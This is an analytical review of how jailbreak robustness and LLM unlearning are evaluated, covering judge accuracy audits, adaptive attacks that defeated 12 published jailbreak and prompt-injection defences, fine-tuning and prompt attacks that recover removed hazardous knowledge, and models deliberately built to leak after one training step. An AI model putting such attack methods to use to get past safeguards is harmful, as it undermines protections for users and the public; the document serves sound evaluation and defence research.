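*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) directly tested the complaint about LLM judges by comparing their decisions with human labels. Leo Schwinn is its corresponding author, so it isn't an independent check on his earlier argument, but the data are public.

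The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, both as plain requests and with four kinds of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 and above counted as harmful.

By this standard, only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers that people checked were harmful. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged the other 5,205 (78%). The paper mistakenly swaps these two percentages.

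The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests, and reached 58% on answers from a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not help much unless it already tends to score harmful answers above harmless ones. For Llama's answers, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance is 50%. Combining several judges doesn't solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that all the others had got wrong.

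#### What this does to attack success rates

Most studies count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produces. To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{ASR} \times P(\text{harmful}\,|\,\text{flagged})$$

If a judge flags an answer for 90 of 100 requests and 22% of flagged answers are harmful, the corrected success rate is about 20%. In the paper's highlighted comparison, an attack called Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and collects up to 10,000 answers, and each extra answer is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

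This correction probably understates Best-of-N's success rate. It assumes that each success depends on one flagged answer, but an attacker who collects many answers needs only one of them to be harmful. If 22% of flagged answers were harmful and the judge's errors were independent, ten flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer with probability $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or about 92%. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure should lie between 22% and 92%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as a success.

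They also looked for requests that judges handle better. Keeping only the 41 with the highest judge accuracy raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. This gives some support to using narrower datasets, but judges that are wrong about three answers in ten are still unreliable. Accuracy would probably also be lower on new answers to these requests, because the researchers selected them for high accuracy on the existing answers.

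#### What the audit leaves out

The "coin flip" result applies to hard cases. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer that people labelled, so the sample contains few of the obvious refusals that make up most answers in an ordinary test. Judges would usually classify those refusals correctly, so a judge with 55% accuracy on this sample could do much better on an ordinary test. The audit also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

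The labels record whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. The share of answers that would help someone do harm was presumably even lower than 22%.

These results affect the HarmBench tests of unlearning, where the judge's reported accuracy of about 94.5% may not hold for answers to adversarial prompts. Mistaking harmless answers for harmful ones would inflate the number of successful attacks, so such errors don't undermine the finding that unlearned models resisted most attacks. They could, however, exaggerate unlearning's advantage over refusal training if refusal-trained models gave more of the harmless answers that judges misclassify.

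### The case of unlearning

Schwinn and colleagues only list unlearning among related problems, whose particular difficulties they leave to later work. Rando and colleagues discuss it in detail in their own position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They assess six areas of research against seven difficulties and find that unlearning has six of the seven. Success is hard to define, attacks have no natural limit, and the data to be forgotten have no clear boundary. It is also hard to search for attacks, to base defences on firm principles, and to measure harm and usefulness. The seventh difficulty, reproducing results, does not apply, presumably because researchers mostly study unlearning on open models that they can run themselves.

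Some of these difficulties arose when researchers moved from deleting one data point to deleting a whole subject. Others come from letting the attacker fine-tune the model. Such an attacker searches over the weights, which often outnumber the adjustable values in an input by about 1,000 to one, so an evaluator has many more settings to get wrong. Without a limit on attacks, defenders have little basis for a principled defence. They train against known attacks, simulate others in the model's activations, or add external filters, but nobody can calculate how much security these methods provide.

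Checking the result is also difficult. Membership inference, which tries to work out whether a model trained on a particular text, is unreliable for large language models because outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data contain, though it may take less computation than training a reference model without the text. Rando and colleagues add that adaptive attacks need careful tuning for each unlearning method. They also cite work by Shi and colleagues in which unlearning damaged other abilities or made a model leak more private information.

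#### A test with an answer key

WMDP avoids some of these difficulties. Each question has one right answer, so nobody has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and other researchers can easily repeat the test on the same open model. WMDP therefore already meets most of Schwinn and colleagues' requirements for a benchmark.

Outside groups have broken unlearning defences, and because they had an answer key and open weights, they could also measure how much knowledge came back. Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outside groups would keep breaking language model defences as they had broken image defences, because the models are so expensive to run and the attacks are so inefficient.

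Low WMDP scores still concealed knowledge, and the worst-case formula helps to explain why. Let $\theta$ be the unlearned weights, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks available to a real attacker (including no attack at all), and $\text{Acc}(a(\theta))$ the accuracy after attack $a$. The developer needs to know

$$A^* = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \text{Acc}(a(\theta)) \ \ge\ \text{Acc}(\theta)$$

The ordinary score, on the right, is only a lower bound on the worst case. When Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU, their adversarial prompt raised this bound, and changing the activations raised it further, to about the original model's score. All three scores may be accurate, but only the last comes close to measuring the knowledge that remained in the model. WMDP provides the output measure, $d_{\text{out}}$, but it doesn't specify which attacks to include and can't provide an upper bound.

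Studies that use the same answer key can still disagree. The two conflicting results for RMU came from the same benchmark and the same weights, so the field needs common attack settings as much as common questions. This is a stronger argument for shared software and leaderboards than for simpler datasets.

A simple test also has to keep what makes the real problem hard. TOFU is simple, but its invented facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's questions about the years of real events avoid this problem and are just as easy to score. Of the unlearning tests so far, theirs is probably the best example of a small problem from which researchers can still learn about the large one.

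### Objections to simpler problems

Simplified problems can fail to represent real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when someone changed the colours, simulated bad weather or put a patch in the scene. People found that they could jailbreak most leading language models of the time by putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely. Automatic attacks had found neither trick. A real attacker also faces a whole system, with filters and monitoring around the model, and may get in through a part that the simplified test leaves out.

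Schwinn and colleagues answer that they want simple problems to complement realistic tests, not replace them. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The same reasoning applies to WMDP. If a model can answer hazardous questions after brief training on harmless text, it hasn't lost the knowledge, even if the test is incomplete. A simple test therefore gives strong evidence against a method that fails it, but much weaker evidence for one that passes.

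Defenders of language models can also use filters that recognise what a request or answer is about. Image researchers lacked this option, and their early detectors of altered pictures mostly failed. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge strong results for such filters, so perhaps researchers should worry less about the model on its own. Rando and colleagues reply that complicated and secret safeguards protect users but also keep outsiders from testing them properly.

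They also warn that a filter may resemble the judge that scores it. Both could then miss the same harmful answers, and the filter would get a nearly perfect score. This concern is realistic because two of the audit's four judges, LlamaGuard-3 and Aegis-Guard, are filter models themselves. The objection matters little anyway for models with public weights, because users can leave the filter out.

Another worry is that rapid progress may soon make results on small models out of date. Some attacks use one language model to jailbreak another, so they may improve without new research, and academics who work on open models may rediscover mistakes that companies already know about. But as Schwinn and colleagues point out, making even a model with 7 billion weights robust is still an unsolved problem. Most unlearning methods also fail on models of about that size. Results on small models therefore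 stay relevant as long as methods keep failing on them, but a method that succeeded on one would still need testing on larger models.

Some researchers think that stopping harmful output is simpler than classifying images correctly, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so this rule is hard to define and even harder to test. Unlearning has a similar problem when a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge.

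Finally, real security may still be the right target. On this view, the problems look harder now only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of them. Some discoveries do depend on examining real products. Schwinn and colleagues mention a flaw in Apple's system for detecting images of child abuse and the failure of tools meant to protect artists' work from image generators. A narrow benchmark would probably not have revealed either problem.

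Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state the purpose of each paper. Exposing a serious weakness in a real system can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, but a paper that aims to advance scientific understanding needs a problem precise enough to measure progress on. A claim that a new unlearning method is more robust than earlier ones is a claim of progress, so it should meet the stricter standard.

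### Have researchers taken up the proposals?

Schwinn and colleagues promised to reassess their arguments a year or more after publication and invited supporters and critics to take part. Two later projects allow a partial assessment.

Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) released *AdversariaLLM*, a software toolbox for jailbreak research, in November. They present it as a response to calls for more consistent evaluation and cite both position papers, though Schwinn is also one of the toolbox's developers. It includes 12 attacks, and a companion package provides 13 judges. The toolbox records every setting, the exact input to the model, and how many queries and how much time and computation each attack uses.

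Errors found in older software support the complaint about complicated evaluations. Some attacks search directly over tokens and can settle on a sequence that no typed text would produce, so the attack could never work on a real chatbot. The usual check for this missed some of these sequences in 94% of 3,000 attack runs. Correcting this and similar errors raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% with the same model, requests and algorithm, a gain that a researcher could easily mistake for a better attack.

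The toolbox makes the usual evaluation more consistent but not much simpler. It still relies on judges, and the audit, which used the toolbox, gives good reason to distrust several of them. None of the toolbox's datasets tests unlearning.

#### A shared benchmark that keeps its attacks secret

The other project comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops common benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight open models on 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. They sent each request plainly and again with jailbreaks. The share of answers that their automated evaluator flagged as unsafe rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with jailbreaks. For indiscriminate weapons it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%, although the lower figure represents only seven of 192 answers.

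The benchmark matches several of the proposals, though its report cites neither position paper. Maple and colleagues chose the models by a published rule, used the same evaluator throughout and measured its errors against human labels. They also report that they couldn't always reproduce the original papers' attack success rates, partly because those papers define a successful jailbreak in different ways.

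But the benchmark is neither narrow nor free of judges, and its evaluator makes many mistakes. On a set of answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates also held in the benchmark itself, and $p$ were the true share of unsafe answers, the evaluator would flag

$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1-p) \ \ge\ 0.379$$

of all answers. It actually flagged 11.08% and 18.65%. The false-alarm rate must therefore be much lower on the benchmark's own answers, perhaps because more of them are clear refusals. Since nobody knows how much lower it is, nobody can work out the true share of unsafe answers. Maple and colleagues themselves warn against treating the rates as precise.

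Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the evaluator may have misread their answers. The results don't show which. The average increase under attack was 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of the benchmark and 7.57 in this one, but the two figures are hard to compare because the models, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed in between.

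MLCommons shows its attacks, altered prompts and evaluator's components only to approved auditors and researchers, whereas Schwinn and colleagues recommended openness. Maple and colleagues argue that developers could train on published prompts or tune their models to a published judge, which would raise scores without improving robustness, and that publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers.

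These are good reasons for secrecy when the subject is weapons, but secrecy prevents most researchers from repeating the test. Proxy objectives could reduce this conflict. Researchers could publish a model that hides a random number, and the attacks that succeeded against it, with much less risk than publishing attacks that extract hazardous biological information.

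## Can robustness be established by testing?

Even a simple, reproducible test is better at refuting a claim of unlearning than at confirming it. If an attack gets correct answers out of a model without supplying them, the knowledge was still in the weights, and the claim of removal is false. If the attack fails, the knowledge may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Nobody can try every attack, since, as Che and colleagues point out, there are vastly more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

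Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. An attack that goes beyond those limits may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim that the defence is robust within them. For example, retraining the weights can't refute a claim that an unlearned model withstands chatbot users, because those users can't change the weights.

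### How much can failed attempts rule out?

Suppose that each attempt with some jailbreak has a 0.1% chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Then

$$P(\text{no success in 1,000}) = 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37, \qquad P(\text{a success in 10,000}) = 1 - 0.999^{10000} \approx 0.99995$$

If each attempt to recover a removed capability has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed. If users then make 10,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

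If all $n$ attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than roughly $3/n$. For 1,000 attempts, that is 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million failed attempts in a row.

Real prompts also differ in how likely they are to work. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success is

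$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

and a few unusually effective prompts can account for most of it. A small test will probably miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how effective they would be. They measured the probability of a harmful answer even when the model didn't give one, and found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by about the same factor.

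For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works one time in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will work about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests that a language model wrote about 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. Still, the results suggest that a developer can learn something about rare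 failures from a test that produced no failures.

All of these calculations assume that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the later requests come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. A real attacker reads the failed answers and changes tactics, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Once someone finds a prompt that works reliably, they can post it online, and the original 0.1% figure no longer applies.

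### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model reads, such as an email). For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They got past all 12, most with success rates above 90%, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

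A defence called MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of adaptive ones. An automated search succeeded against another defence, MELON, 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with that information.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

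Nasr and colleagues selected the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of all published defences would fail. They also didn't test unlearning of hazardous knowledge. But one of the 12 was circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting. When Che and colleagues tested it as an unlearning method, their best prompt attack reached only 28% on hazardous biology. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger search on a model trained with the same technique to refuse harmful requests, and succeeded on 100% of their HarmBench requests. The two results don't conflict, because getting a model to comply is easier than getting expert knowledge out of it, but the second makes it harder to believe that 28% is the most a prompt could recover.

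### Sampling error

A benchmark score would change somewhat if the researchers had written different questions of the same kind. For accuracy $A$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

A score of 30% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, compared with almost 10 points for a score near 50% on a set of 100 questions.

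Diamant and colleagues used 100 boundary questions in each field, reasoning that this was enough to detect a significant loss. That is enough to detect the largest losses, such as RMU's fall from 100% to 26% on Llama, but not to rank methods that score close together. ELM scored 48% on the biology boundary questions and OrthoGrad 38%, but the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 14 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the two models question by question would probably narrow that margin.

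The same calculation applies to scores under attack. The strongest of the three attacks raised RMU's biology score on Llama from 25.0% to 28.1%, but the margin of error on that 3.1-point increase was about 3.4 points, so the attack may not have recovered any biology knowledge.

Reporting the best of many attacks biases the score slightly upward, because some useless attacks will score well by luck. If 24 useless prompts produced independent scores around 25%, the best would be about 2.4 points too high on average. The best of Łucki and colleagues' 24 attack texts raised RMU's score by 24 points, which is far too much to be luck. When the gain is only a few points, researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the best attack on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

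### Checking that the attack works

An attack can also fail because of a bug or poorly chosen settings. Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for catching such mistakes in tests of image classifiers. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item, but some of the checks still help in testing unlearned models.

An attacker who makes more effort should never get a worse result, because they can always use the simpler attack. The simplest attack on an unlearned model is to ask the question directly, so the reported worst-case score should be at least as high as the plain score. SimNPO on Zephyr fails this check, since its reported worst case was lower. Fine-tuning for too long can damage a model, so the evaluator should save copies during training and count the best one.

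Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of search steps to see whether the attack improves. If it does, the search ended too early. This test would be a simple way to investigate the two conflicting results for RMU on Zephyr.

By the same reasoning, an attacker with white-box access should never do worse than one with black-box access. But for ELM on Zephyr, Crescendo scored 54.1% on biology, while the white-box search scored 49.3%. That gap is larger than the sampling error, so the white-box search must have missed a stronger attack. For RMU on Zephyr, a conversational attack also scored higher than the white-box search in cybersecurity, by 31.8% to 31.0%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

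An attack with no limits should always succeed. Someone who can change a picture as much as they like can replace a cat with a dog, so if an unlimited attack on a classifier fails, the attack software is faulty. The equivalent test for an unlearned model is to put the answer in the prompt or train the model on the hazardous texts. Accuracy should then rise to about its original level, and if it doesn't, either the attack or the model is broken. A rise in accuracy isn't evidence that the model retained the knowledge, because the attacker supplied it. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how large a change an unlimited attack needs instead of how often it succeeds. For unlearning, that would be the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge.

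Their recommendation to score each example separately, and count it as broken if any attack succeeds on it, would mislead on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses afresh among four options each time, and the evaluator tries three attacks and the plain question. At least one of the four guesses will be right with probability $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%. The original Llama model scored 69% on the biology questions, so a model that knows nothing would appear to have recovered almost completely. The evaluator should average each attack's score over all the questions before taking the maximum, or require written answers, which are much harder to guess.

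### What can researchers prove?

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the weakness of relying on failed attacks as evidence. Some unlearning methods provide one, but they require the developer to prepare for unlearning during the original training. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) consider this particularly impractical for language models and instead offer a guarantee about the model's answers.

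#### Limits on how often a model leaks

Most tests of written answers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so asking again can produce a different answer. Scholten and colleagues sample $n$ answers to the same question and count the number that leak, $S_n$. They then calculate

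$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S_n + 1,\; n - S_n)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard tool for estimating an unknown proportion. With a confidence of at least $1-\alpha$, the true chance that the next answer leaks is no higher than $M_{\text{bin}}$. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.29%.

They also give a bound for partial leaks, such as an answer that reproduces some of a protected text:

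$$M_{\text{gen}}(x) = 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

$F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that leak no more than a fraction $x$ of the information. This bound holds for every $x$ at once but is much looser. With 1,024 answers, it can't fall below 3.8%, even if none of them leaked anything.

Scholten and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had made to forget *Harry Potter*. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. With sampling, the bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound is also high when there are few samples, so a bound above 10% doesn't mean the model leaks that often. But the sampled answers included correct ones that greedy decoding had missed.

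The guarantee covers only the exact prompt that the researchers sampled from, as they acknowledge, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes a few words. A developer can also improve the bound without removing any knowledge from the model. Scholten and colleagues' own unlearning method makes answers about forgotten subjects less varied, so repeated sampling turns up fewer leaks. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will get a very good bound even if the right answer is still in its weights.

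#### Models that change after the test

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a limit on black-box testing. Even with unlimited prompts, an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can't certify how it will behave after further training. The reason is that different weights can compute exactly the same function. If a model's last two steps multiply by the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $A$,

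$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)\,x$$

The two versions give identical outputs, but training changes them differently. For example, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ gives $f(1) = 1$ both when $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and when $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$. After one training step towards $f(1) = 0$, with squared loss and a step size of 0.001, $f(1)$ is 0.998 in the balanced version and about −9 in the unbalanced one. Bakman and colleagues show that with larger matrices, someone can choose $A$ so that one harmless training step produces a particular forbidden output.

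The proof assumes a single step with squared loss that changes only the last two linear layers. It excludes some special cases, such as a model that already fits the new data perfectly. It shows that for any given update, there could be a model that fails after it, but it doesn't establish how common such models are.

Bakman and colleagues then built models of this kind from Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models to withhold answers about TOFU's invented authors, but to give the answers after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. That step raised the leakage score from 0 to 1 in both models. A step on instructions from another dataset raised it to 1 in Llama but only 0.175 in Mistral, and a step on maths problems caused no leakage in either.

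The researchers deliberately trained the models to fail, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary unlearning produces such an extreme weakness, and they say they don't know whether it does. Ordinary unlearning does produce milder forms, as Che and colleagues showed with a single training step on harmless biology papers.

An evaluator with the weights can avoid the problem by training a copy and testing it again. For a closed model that customers can fine-tune, an outside evaluator would need at least the same fine-tuning access as those customers.

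### A protocol for testing removal

No single check is enough, but a combination of them could support a much stronger claim than a low WMDP score does:

1. State the attacker's access and budget before the test. Access might mean text alone, text with the model's probabilities, or the weights. Assume that the attacker knows which unlearning method the developer used. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't really secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours, so the budget should be at least that large.
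2. Design attacks for the particular method, and have people try as well as software. Test each attack first on a model that is known to contain hidden knowledge, and keep increasing the search until the results level off.
3. Report the highest average accuracy across all the attacks and the plain questions. Use the same attack text for every question, as Che and colleagues did, so that it can't contain the answers.
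4. Run a split-facts test, retraining the model on some of the removed facts and asking about the others.
5. Ask safe questions from neighbouring subjects, both with and without the attacks. About 400 questions would give a margin of 5 points.
6. Repeat all the attacks on a never-trained reference model of the same size and general ability.

The reference model's score is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing, because both models can use clues in the answer options. If the same attack brings both to 40%, the result shows no sign of leftover knowledge in the unlearned model.

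It also makes retraining on the hazardous texts informative. Let $T$ be the least training, over all the settings tried, that brings a model to a chosen accuracy. Then compare

$$\text{relative relearning effort} = \frac{T_{\text{unlearned}}}{T_{\text{reference}}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that the unlearned model had a head start, presumably because it retained some of the knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, the ratio for RMU was about 0.14 when the reference was a strictly filtered model. This comparison could also detect facts hidden one at a time, which the split-facts test can miss, because a model should relearn hidden facts faster than it could learn them for the first time.

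A ratio above 1 is harder to interpret. Glarou and Jaggi's combination of filtering and gradient ascent has a ratio of about 20 relative to filtering alone, but that model can't have known 20 times less. Something in its weights was making the subject harder to learn, which is useful for security but doesn't mean the knowledge was removed more thoroughly.

If a model passed all six steps, attackers with the stated access and budget would have gained no measurable advantage over attackers using a reference model that never learned the material. That would be good evidence for the unlearning method, and stronger evidence if outsiders had run the attacks. But a better attack could still overturn the result, and the result would apply only to the version tested. The comparison also wouldn't detect hazardous information that the model could infer from the science it retained, because the reference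 model could infer it too.

Cost is the main practical obstacle, especially because a fair comparison needs several reference models to allow for chance differences in training. Researchers can afford this for small models, but a developer who had paid for a full-scale reference model could release it instead of using unlearning. The protocol is therefore better suited to comparing methods on small models than to certifying a large one. A developer who relied on it to certify a large model would have to assume that a method that works on a small model also works on a much larger one.
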